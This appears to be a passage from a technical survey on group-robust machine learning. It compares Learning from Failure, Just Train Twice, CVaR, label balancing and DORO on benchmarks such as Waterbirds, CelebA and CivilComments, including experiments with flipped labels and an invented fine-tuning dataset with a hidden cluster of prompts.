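Chen and colleagues try to do without side information. They assume that the unstable features vary between environments, and that either the stable or the unstable part is more closely tied to the label in all of them. This excludes their own example, in which B is the better predictor in one environment and the worse in the other. The assumption alone does not resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, though they state that it does. In one account of those data, the stable feature is wrong 25% of the time and the unstable one is wrong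 10% and 20% of the time in the two environments. In the other account, the stable feature is wrong 15% of the time and the unstable one 20% and 30%. Both accounts satisfy the assumption and give the same pooled data. Choosing between them also requires knowing which kind of feature is more closely tied to the label. Their method gets this from a helper model that is supposed to rely on the unstable part, but nobody can confirm from the pooled data that it does.

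## Benchmarks with withheld group labels: upweighting high-loss examples

Benchmarks with labelled groups allow checks that are impossible with pooled data alone. In the usual design, the training algorithm sees only the inputs and their target labels. The experimenters keep the group labels to measure accuracy in each group at the end and to see which training examples the algorithm upweighted. They also tune settings such as the learning rate on a smaller validation set with group labels, so the algorithm gets some indirect help from those labels.

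Two methods tested this way, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice (JTT), train a first model and then give more weight to the examples it does badly on. In a 2021 comparison, JTT recovered most of the advantage that Group DRO gets from knowing the groups. But the choice of upweighted examples suggests that much of this gain came from upweighting examples with rare labels, and a hidden cluster of prompts may not have a rare label.

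### Four datasets with known groups

Three of the four standard datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, on which Sagawa and colleagues found large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. CelebA's labels are blond and not blond. In MultiNLI, the groups combine the relation between the two sentences with whether a negation word is present.

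The fourth benchmark, CivilComments, contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. In the training data, toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic identities. For each of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black and female, the benchmark has one group of toxic comments that mention it and one group of non-toxic comments that do. The 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

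Ordinary training does worst on waterbirds on land, blond men, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, and toxic comments that mention Christians. Each of these groups makes up about 1% of its training set, twice the share of the hidden cluster in the invented dataset. In all four datasets, a group is defined by a label and some other property, so all its members share a label.

### Learning from Failure: a deliberately biased first model

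Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that a shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the task. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images had the colour typical of their digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit was right on only 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated. The same network reached 96.4% when colour and digit were unrelated in the training images too. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. In the harmful case, the loss on images that fit the shortcut soon fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rose and came down later.

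The method uses this order of learning to find the exceptions. It trains two networks side by side on the same batches. One of them is meant to rely on the shortcut, and it minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient times $p^q$. At $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its ordinary gradient, but one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 32%. The network learns mostly from examples it already gets right, which strengthens its early reliance on the shortcut. As $q$ approaches zero, the loss turns into ordinary cross-entropy and the effect disappears.

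The other network minimizes the ordinary loss, but with a weight on each example that Nam and colleagues call relative difficulty:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}.$$

Here $\ell_B$ is the biased network's ordinary loss on the example, and $\ell_D$ is the ordinary loss of the second, "debiased" network. An exception to the shortcut might have losses of 3.0 and 1.0, which gives a weight of 0.75. For an image that fits the shortcut, losses of 0.05 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.09. Both networks change after every batch, so the weights change throughout training.

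On the coloured digits, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. The gain depended entirely on the first network's bias. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2% on examples that went against the link between gender and hair colour. Group DRO, which used group labels, reached 83.4%.

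The method fails if the easy feature is the one the model should use, as it did on Lin and colleagues' digits, where colour was the stable feature. It can also upweight mislabelled examples. Earlier work found that networks learn randomly labelled examples late too, a finding Nam and colleagues compare with their own learning curves. The biased network can therefore have a high loss on an example either because the example is an exception to the shortcut or because its label is wrong.

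### Just Train Twice: an early-stopped model and its errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the pair of interacting networks with two ordinary training runs, one after the other:

1. Train an identification model by ERM and stop after $T$ epochs, that is, $T$ passes through the training data.
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. These examples form the error set $E$.
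3. Train the final model by ERM on a dataset that contains each member of $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

The last step minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i ,$$

so $\lambda = 1$ would be ordinary training. Tuning led to a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on the two text datasets.

The early stop keeps the error set informative. If $T$ is too large, the model fits all its training data and the set is empty. If $T$ is too small, the set approaches the whole dataset, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the identification model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and fell outside that range. On the other three datasets, one or two epochs were enough.

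Like CVaR, JTT upweights high-loss examples, but it chooses them only once and leaves all other examples at their ordinary weight. Unlike CVaR, it does not bound the loss of every sufficiently large group, so the case for it is based on experiments.

### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared five methods on the four datasets. They used a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, for the photographs and a pretrained BERT for the text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

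| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | no | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The ERM figures are higher than those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found 60.0% on Waterbirds. This is probably because Liu and colleagues also chose ERM's settings and stopping point for worst-group accuracy, which makes it a stronger baseline.

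JTT closed about half of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on MultiNLI and 95% of it on CivilComments, with an average of 75% over the four datasets. But it lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% under ERM to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

We can infer little from CVaR's weak results about how it would do on text at a level that matches the worst group's share of the data. Liu and colleagues tried levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on every dataset, all far above the 1% share of the worst groups, so the full guarantee did not cover those groups. They added a level equal to the smallest group's share, 0.0085, only on CelebA. Tuning selected that level, and CVaR gained 17 points over ERM, by far its largest improvement, although average accuracy dropped to 82.5%. On both text datasets, tuning selected 0.5, which spreads the weight over half of the examples.

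Learning from Failure also had an unfavourable setting on CivilComments. The selected $q$ was 0.00001, which makes generalized cross-entropy almost identical to the ordinary loss and so does little to bias the first network. Nam and colleagues had found on coloured digits that the method gains nothing without a deliberately biased first network, so an improvement of only 1.4 points is unsurprising.

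JTT's best result relative to Group DRO is on CivilComments, but Liu and colleagues report that simple label balancing achieves worst-group accuracy comparable to Group DRO's on that dataset. Label balancing gives the toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight. It needs no group labels in training, no first model and no error set, so it is the natural baseline for any method meant to find hidden groups in classification data.

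### Which examples received the weight

Liu and colleagues used the withheld labels to examine the error sets. The first three columns of figures in the table below are theirs. The last two are approximations calculated from those figures and the upweighting factors.

| Dataset | Worst group as share of training data | Share of the worst group that is in the error set | Worst group as share of the error set | Error set as share of training data | Worst group as share of training weight in JTT |
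|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5.5% | 16% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% | 8% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 31% | 1.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% | 3.4% |

JTT's error sets contained between 67% and 97% of the worst group, but the worst group made up only 2% to 19% of each error set. On MultiNLI, the first model misclassified almost a third of the training data, so upweighting raised the worst group's share of the weight only from 1.0% to 1.7%. JTT also improved least over ERM on that dataset.

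Most of the examples in the error sets came from other groups, and in three of the datasets they had a clear pattern. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were at least ten times rarer. These rates imply that the first model labelled almost everything non-toxic, missing about 96% of the toxic comments in every identity group and wrongly flagging at most 1% of the non-toxic ones. Upweighting its errors by a factor of 6 gave them about 43% of the training weight, so JTT came close to balancing the two labels. This explains why label balancing alone works about as well on CivilComments.

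The rarer label also dominated the error sets for the image datasets. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training images, and about half of the error set was waterbirds on water, even though ERM classifies that group with 96.3% accuracy. In CelebA, 15% of the people are blond, and about three quarters of the error set was blond women, a group that ERM classifies with 89.1% accuracy.

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead used the true group labels to upweight only the exceptions to each shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but well below JTT. Correcting for the rarer label was therefore a substantial part of what JTT did.

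*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) later found the same dependence in a method that retrains only the last layer of a trained network. Without class balancing, retraining the last layer did not improve worst-group accuracy over ERM. The paper points out that groups are subdivisions of classes, so balancing the classes also makes the groups somewhat more balanced, without any group labels.

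CVaR selected examples much less consistently than JTT. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selected examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, and at times CVaR selected as little as 20% of the group. On CelebA, the worst group made up a slightly larger share of the selection than in JTT, but the low $\alpha$ limited CVaR to selecting only 13% of the group. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the weight kept falling during training. Such changes are likely when examples are selected by current loss, because once the model has learned the selected examples, others have the highest losses and replace them.

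To test whether this movement matters, Liu and colleagues made JTT behave more like CVaR by recomputing the error set from the current model at regular intervals while training the final model on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with a fixed error set, and fell to 77.1% and 72.1% with updates every 10 and 20 epochs. With updates every 30 and 50 epochs it was 86.8% and 88.6%, so the error set did not have to stay fixed for the whole run.

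### Why the exact examples hardly mattered

In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random example from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%.

This is probably because any waterbird on land shows the model the same thing, that a waterbird can appear without water behind it. How much the model gains in training by relying on the background depends on the total weight of each combination of bird and background, and swapping examples within groups doesn't change those totals. The error set is therefore a rough way to set group weights, and it matters little which individual errors it contains. This would help someone trying to protect a hidden cluster, because a method would not need to find every failing prompt as long as the cluster as a whole got more weight.

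The test is weak for the worst group, though, because the error set already contained 49 of that group's 56 training images, leaving only seven others to swap in. It is more informative about waterbirds on water, because the error set contained only about 13% of that group.

Worst-group accuracy did drop significantly when Liu and colleagues took the images in the error set whose background matched the bird and replaced them with random matching-background images, ignoring the bird label. Most images with a matching background show landbirds on land, so the replacement removed much of the extra weight on waterbirds. A similar replacement among the images with a mismatched background made little difference.

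The swap within groups also suggests that wrong labels were probably a minor influence on this dataset, although *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds does contain mislabelled images. A misclassified example is more likely to have a wrong label than a random example from the same group. If wrong labels in the error set had been lowering JTT's accuracy, the swap should have raised it, but accuracy fell slightly. Experiments that flip labels on purpose test the effect of label noise more directly.

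### JTT and its relatives on the invented dataset

Free-text responses don't fall into classes, so a developer applying JTT to them has to define an error in some other way, for instance as a loss above 1.0. In the invented dataset, the error set then contains all 3,500 high-loss pairs, of which 500 are in the hidden cluster and 3,000 have wrong labels. With these pairs upweighted by a factor of 20, the total weight is $20 \times 3{,}500 + 96{,}500 = 166{,}500$.

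| Part of the data | Pairs | Share under ERM | Share under JTT, factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster | 500 | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Wrong labels | 3,000 | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| Ordinary pairs | 96,500 | 96.5% | 58.0% |

JTT finds the whole cluster and raises its share of the weight twelvefold, but it does the same for the mislabelled examples. The ratio of the cluster's weight to theirs stays at one to six whatever the upweighting factor. As the factor grows, the cluster's share approaches one seventh, which is also the ceiling for CVaR.

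The cluster makes up 14% of this error set, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues found for real worst groups. But the other 86% of the invented dataset's error set consists of bad demonstrations, and upweighting them teaches the model to imitate them. On Waterbirds, the remaining examples were mostly images of the rarer bird or of landbirds on water, and upweighting them helped. The worst group's share of an error set is therefore a poor guide to whether JTT will work, unless one also knows what else the set contains.

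Label balancing can't serve as a substitute in fine-tuning, because demonstration responses do not fall into a few classes, and the prompts in a hidden cluster may have ordinary answers. Preference data has no rarer label to correct for either, since each pair has one preferred and one rejected response. The part of JTT's success that came from rare labels would therefore not carry over.

Learning from Failure can do somewhat better, because it weights each example by comparing two models' losses on it. Suppose the biased model has a loss of 2.0 on the cluster, 3.0 on the wrong labels and 0.02 on the ordinary pairs, while the second model has a loss of 0.2 on both the cluster and the ordinary pairs but still 3.0 on the wrong labels. The weight is then 0.91 for a cluster pair, 0.50 for a wrong label and 0.09 for an ordinary pair. The cluster gets about 4% of the total weight and the wrong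 labels 14%. This advantage lasts only until the second model memorizes the wrong labels. When its loss on them has also fallen to 0.2, their weight rises to 0.94, slightly above that of the cluster.

Qiu and colleagues take another route, which avoids the early stop in JTT. They train a first model to convergence on 80% of the data and compute weights on the remaining 20%, which the model has not seen and so cannot have memorized. They then retrain only the last layer on this held-out part. If the first model gives probability $\hat{p}_i$ to the correct class $y_i$, the weight is

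$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly poor predictions count and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class, so label balancing is part of the formula. On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight, fairly close to an even split.

Wrong labels remain a problem even with held-out data, because the first model usually gives a low probability to a wrong label it wasn't trained on. If each response in the invented dataset were a single token and the held-out part had the same mix and losses, using $\gamma = 4.4$ without the class correction would give about 5% of the weight to the cluster and about 45% to the wrong labels.

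### Retests in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 results are for ResNet and BERT, and later retests of JTT on text are mixed. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) retested JTT on BERT in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* and found clear gains on most datasets. On CivilComments, JTT's minority-group accuracy was 69.9%, matching Group DRO's 69.5%. JTT did not improve 10th-percentile accuracy on Amazon reviews.

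In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI, another dataset for the same task. JTT was less accurate than ERM on SNLI with both models. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-style model with only 3.2 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems. JTT did not change their robustness score, which measures how well the model does when a shortcut contradicts the correct answer.

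| Retest | Model | Measure | ERM | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korakakis and colleagues | BERT | CivilComments, minority groups | 63.5% | 69.9% |
| Korakakis and colleagues | BERT | MultiNLI training, test data without the shortcut | 62.4% | 71.8% |
| Korakakis and colleagues | BERT | Amazon reviews, 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT | MultiNLI training, SNLI test data | 80.1% | 75.4% |
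| Ravuru and Srivastava | RoBERTa | MultiNLI training, SNLI test data | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | small GPT-style | Synthetic problems, robustness | 19.4 | 19.0 |

The two sets of results for models trained on MultiNLI measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Korakakis and colleagues tested on separate data built so that the shortcut fails, while accuracy on SNLI is an average over an ordinary dataset. JTT can lower average accuracy while raising accuracy on the worst group, as it did on MultiNLI in 2021.

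Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments tests because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few in their view for upweighting to work. Yet their ERM model reached only 59.0% in the worst group, so it still had the problem JTT was designed to fix. In the 2021 experiment, the error set contained about 11% of the training data because the first model was so poorly trained that it missed nearly all toxic comments. A stronger first model makes fewer errors, which gives JTT fewer examples to upweight, even if the model still fails a group on the test data.

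Cao and colleagues' synthetic data may have tested label noise as much as groups. They describe 70% of the training examples as following the shortcut rule and 30% as following the true rule, but only the true rule counts as correct in the test. If the rules determine the labels, as this description suggests, most training labels are wrong wherever the two rules disagree. Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong cannot be expected to fix those labels. Filtering the data raised the robustness score to 54.6.

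None of these retests applies JTT to a current large language model. The largest model Korakakis and colleagues tested was a three-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, and at that size they compared only ERM and their own method. JTT appears often in recent tables, which can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) both repeat JTT's worst-group accuracies from 2021, which were 86.7%, 81.1%, 72.6% and 69.3%.

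Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, made the tests harder by changing the split between training and test data so that the rare group itself looks different at test time. They report that existing robust methods consistently fail under this change. This matters for a hidden cluster because a few hundred training prompts may not represent the ones users send later.

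Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared 19 algorithms, including JTT and Learning from Failure, on text classification where the link between a text's label and its source changes. They found that balancing the training data to remove this link remained a strong baseline. This requires more information than label balancing, because someone must have recorded the source of each text.

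*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) also uses CivilComments and MultiNLI, but to study worst-group gains from optimizing the prompt, without any reweighted training. Its MultiNLI groups are genres of text instead of combinations of label and presence of negation words, and its test sets contain equally many examples for each group and label. Worst-group accuracies on its version of MultiNLI are therefore not comparable with JTT's 72.6%.

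## Experiments that add or remove wrong labels

A method can score low on a benchmark for reasons other than wrong labels, such as a badly chosen $\alpha$ or stopping point. To test more directly whether wrong labels are the cause, researchers can flip a known share of the training labels, keep the inputs, model and method the same, and measure worst-group accuracy on clean test data. If accuracy falls sharply with a reweighting method but barely falls with ordinary training, the likely reason is how the reweighting method uses the wrong labels.

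### COMPAS: removing high-loss examples, then flipping labels

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tests both adding and removing wrong labels in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. It has 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups, White, Others, Male and Female. The paper trains a small network with ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO, none of which uses group labels.

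On the original data, the two robust methods, CVaR and χ²-DRO, had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimization was working. Zhai and colleagues then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times, each time with a fresh model. On the 4,049 remaining examples, both robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM barely changed, but both robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

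The removal step is weak evidence about wrong labels, because nobody checked what the 1,000 removed examples were. They may include real minority cases that ERM had failed to learn, and many may be correctly recorded people whose behaviour was hard to predict. ERM is right about only 69% of people in the test data, so such people could easily make up a fifth of the training data. The four groups are also too large to show whether the removal hurt a smaller group. The flipping step is clearer evidence about wrong labels, because the experimenters knew that the new labels were wrong.

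### When the error set fills with wrong labels

Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, ran the same kind of test on JTT and Learning from Failure. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels in two image benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
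| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |

Wrong labels did little harm to Learning from Failure on Waterbirds, but it had beaten ERM there by only two points on clean labels. Wherever a method had a large advantage on clean labels, it lost that advantage and much more.

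With 20% noise on Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%. A coin toss would score 50%, so the model had learned to give the wrong answer. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped and the error set consists of exactly those examples. After upweighting by a factor $\lambda$, the wrong labels have a total weight of $\lambda\eta$ and the right ones $1-\eta$, so the wrong ones dominate when

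$$\lambda > \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The threshold is 9 at 10% noise and 4 at 20%. Oh and colleagues followed JTT's original set-up, which used factors of 100 and 50 on these datasets. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was still 67% at 10% noise, so the arithmetic overstates the damage there, probably because the real error sets were less pure. A reversed pair in preference data is an exact flip of this kind, and the threshold would be about 32 at the invented dataset's 3% noise.

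Making the first model more accurate increases the number of wrongly labelled examples in the error set and reduces the number that the model itself gets wrong. Suppose the model predicts the true class for 95% of all examples, and 10% of the labels are flipped. Then 9.5% of the data enter the error set because the label is wrong, and 4.5% because the model is wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that using a noise-resistant loss for the first model fails because the model correctly disagrees with the wrong labels, which puts those examples in the error set.

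RAD and SELF both retrain only the last layer of a network. RAD upweights the errors of a strongly regularized first model, while SELF retrains only on the errors with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, 10% label noise lowered RAD's worst-group accuracy from 91.2% to 79.3% and SELF's from 92.8% to 7.6%. Accuracy fell further for SELF, which concentrates more on the highest losses.

These experiments probably overstate the harm that the same number of ordinary annotation mistakes would do. A random flip usually falls on an example the model would otherwise classify easily, so the wrong label produces a very high loss. Annotators make more of their mistakes on ambiguous examples, where the loss is lower. Oh and colleagues also tested a dataset with natural noise, where the task is to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein and the measurements come from different laboratory conditions.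 Giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss raised the mean squared error in the worst group from 0.86 to 1.20. The results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.24), but the change was in the same direction as with artificial flips.

### DORO: trim first, then reweight

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the very highest losses and apply DRO to what is left. They call it DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimization. The user chooses a fraction $\varepsilon$ to drop and a level $\alpha$ for the rest. Each training step goes as follows:

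1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and drop the highest $\lfloor \varepsilon n \rfloor$ of them.
3. Compute the CVaR or χ² objective on the remaining examples, using its threshold form.
4. Update the model to reduce that objective.

The dropped examples stay in the dataset, and one that has a lower loss in a later batch counts again.

In the invented dataset, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ equals the share of wrong labels. If DORO could sort all 100,000 pairs at once, it would drop the 3,000 pairs with a loss of 3.0. The worst 0.5% of the other 97,000 is 485 pairs, all from the hidden cluster, which has a loss of 2.0. The cluster would therefore get all the weight, whereas plain CVaR at $\alpha = 0.005$ gave it none. Repairing the cluster would now lower the objective from 2.0 to 0.2.

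Now suppose the model does even worse on the cluster, with a loss of 3.5 per pair. DORO drops the 500 cluster pairs first, then 2,500 of the wrong labels. The remaining 500 wrong labels then have the highest losses and receive all the weight. Plain CVaR would have put all the weight on the cluster. Trimming therefore protects the cluster from the wrong labels only while the cluster's losses are lower than theirs.

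The result also depends on a close guess of $\varepsilon$:

| Cluster loss | ε | Weight on wrong labels | Weight on hidden cluster | Weight on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 (plain CVaR) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0275 | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0325 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 2.0 | 0.035 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3.5 | 0.03 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

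The cluster gets extra weight only when $\varepsilon$ lies between about 2.5% and 3.5%. The margin on either side is about half a percentage point, which is the size of the cluster, so the rarer the group, the more precisely a developer would have to know the noise rate.

Small batches make it even harder to separate the cluster from the wrong labels. With 64 pairs per batch, step 2 drops one pair, but a batch contains 1.9 wrong labels on average. The worst remaining pair has a wrong label in 58% of batches and comes from the cluster in 8%. For plain CVaR, the figures were 86% and 4%, so trimming helps, but the cluster still gets far less weight than the wrong labels.

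### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. They defined 16 overlapping groups in CelebA and 16 in CivilComments, so the CelebA figures are not comparable with those for the usual four groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with 95% confidence intervals for the mean, from ten runs each on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments.

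| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1% | 72.2 ± 3.1% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6% | 67.8 ± 3.2% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1% | 68.3 ± 1.8% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

DORO has a higher mean than the corresponding DRO method in every comparison, but some of the differences are uncertain. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO is 4.1 points above CVaR, with a combined uncertainty of about 4.9 points. It is 3.4 points above ERM, only slightly more than the combined uncertainty of 3.3. Plain CVaR is DORO with $\varepsilon = 0$, so DORO also had the advantage of being tuned over more combinations of settings.

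The clearest evidence for trimming comes from CelebA. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, CVaR reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.9%, and dropping the worst 0.5% of each batch (two images out of 400) raised it to 72.2%. Trimming also made training steadier. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 points with CVaR to 16.8 with DORO, which is still about twice ERM's 8.6.

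The best values of $\alpha$ on CelebA were between 0.1 and 0.25, although the smallest group makes up about 0.008 of the data. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO did best at 0.1, about 27 times the smallest group's share. These values are larger than the smallest groups' shares, so CVaR's guarantee does not cover those groups. Smaller values may have done worse because they can put all the weight on examples with wrong labels. They may also leave too few examples to learn from, since at $\alpha = 0.008$ a batch of 400 would leave only three images.

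When Zhai and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. They conjecture that this value is the dataset's real noise level. The same curve could arise if larger values of $\varepsilon$ removed members of the smallest group, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. On CivilComments, the selected $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 (1%), which is larger than the smallest group's share of 0.37%.

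All these results depend on group labels in the validation data, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they chose the stopping point by average accuracy instead, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as ERM's 45.8% under the same rule. It was 39.8% when they chose the model with the lowest CVaR and 41.3% when they chose the one with the lowest DORO objective.

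### The theorems and the size of the group

DORO's theory assumes that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from a clean distribution and a share $\varepsilon$ from an arbitrary distribution of outliers. Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DORO objective comes close to the lowest CVaR achievable on the clean distribution. If the mean squared loss on clean data is bounded, the gap shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and faster if higher moments are bounded too.

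They also prove that no algorithm with access only to the contaminated data can improve on this rate. The proof uses two models and data that cannot show which is better. Suppose model A has a loss of zero on 97% of the examples and 3.0 on the remaining 3%, while model B has a loss of 0.45 on everything, and take $\alpha = 0.1$. If the 3% are genuine, the CVaR is 0.9 for A and 0.45 for B, so B is better. If they are outliers, it is 0 for A and 0.45 for B, so A is better. In either case, choosing the wrong model raises the CVaR by 0.45. A larger sample would not help, because the missing information is about where the data came from, as with the hidden environments.

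Another theorem concerns the groups directly. Let $L_g$ be the mean loss of group $g$ on clean data, for any group with a share of at least $\alpha$, let $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ be the DORO objective on the contaminated data, and let $\sigma^2$ bound the mean squared loss on clean data. Then

$$\max_g L_g \;\le\; \max\left\{\, 3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} \,\right\}.$$

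With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the second term is $600\,\sigma \times 0.176$, or about $105\,\sigma$. This is looser than a bound that doesn't depend on the training method. If the mean squared loss over the clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, then within a group of share $\alpha$ it is at most $\sigma^2/\alpha$, so the group's mean loss is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, here about $14\,\sigma$. In the invented dataset, $\sigma$ is about 0.25 on the clean pairs, so the theorem limits the cluster's loss to 26 and the simpler bound limits it to 3.5. The cluster's actual loss is 2.0.

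Comparing the two expressions shows when the theorem can be informative. Its second term is below the trivial bound only if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < \frac{\alpha}{9},$$

so the noise has to be less than about a ninth of the group's share. For the hidden cluster, that means at most 55 wrong labels in 100,000 pairs instead of 3,000.

A sharper proof could improve the constant, but part of the limit comes from trimming. If a group is no larger than the fraction that DORO drops, the whole group can disappear from the objective, and the developer can then learn nothing about the group from a low value. The theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of losses, so DORO can still isolate the cluster in the favourable case above. But the developer cannot tell from the objective whether the case is favourable.

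### Later work on contaminated data

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, add that DORO's theorems describe the exact minimum of its objective, but nobody has shown that its algorithm gets near that minimum. They also consider CVaR and similar objectives a poor starting point for contaminated data.

Li and colleagues' own method uses a different adversary, which moves the inputs instead of reweighting examples and must keep the average distance moved below a limit $\rho$. For linear models with suitable losses, such as logistic regression, this problem is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary average loss plus a penalty proportional to $\rho$ and to the size of the model's parameters. The method must still estimate averages from data in which someone has inspected the clean sample and replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$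 of it with arbitrary points. They do this with algorithms from robust statistics, and prove that an efficient procedure comes within order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best objective value.

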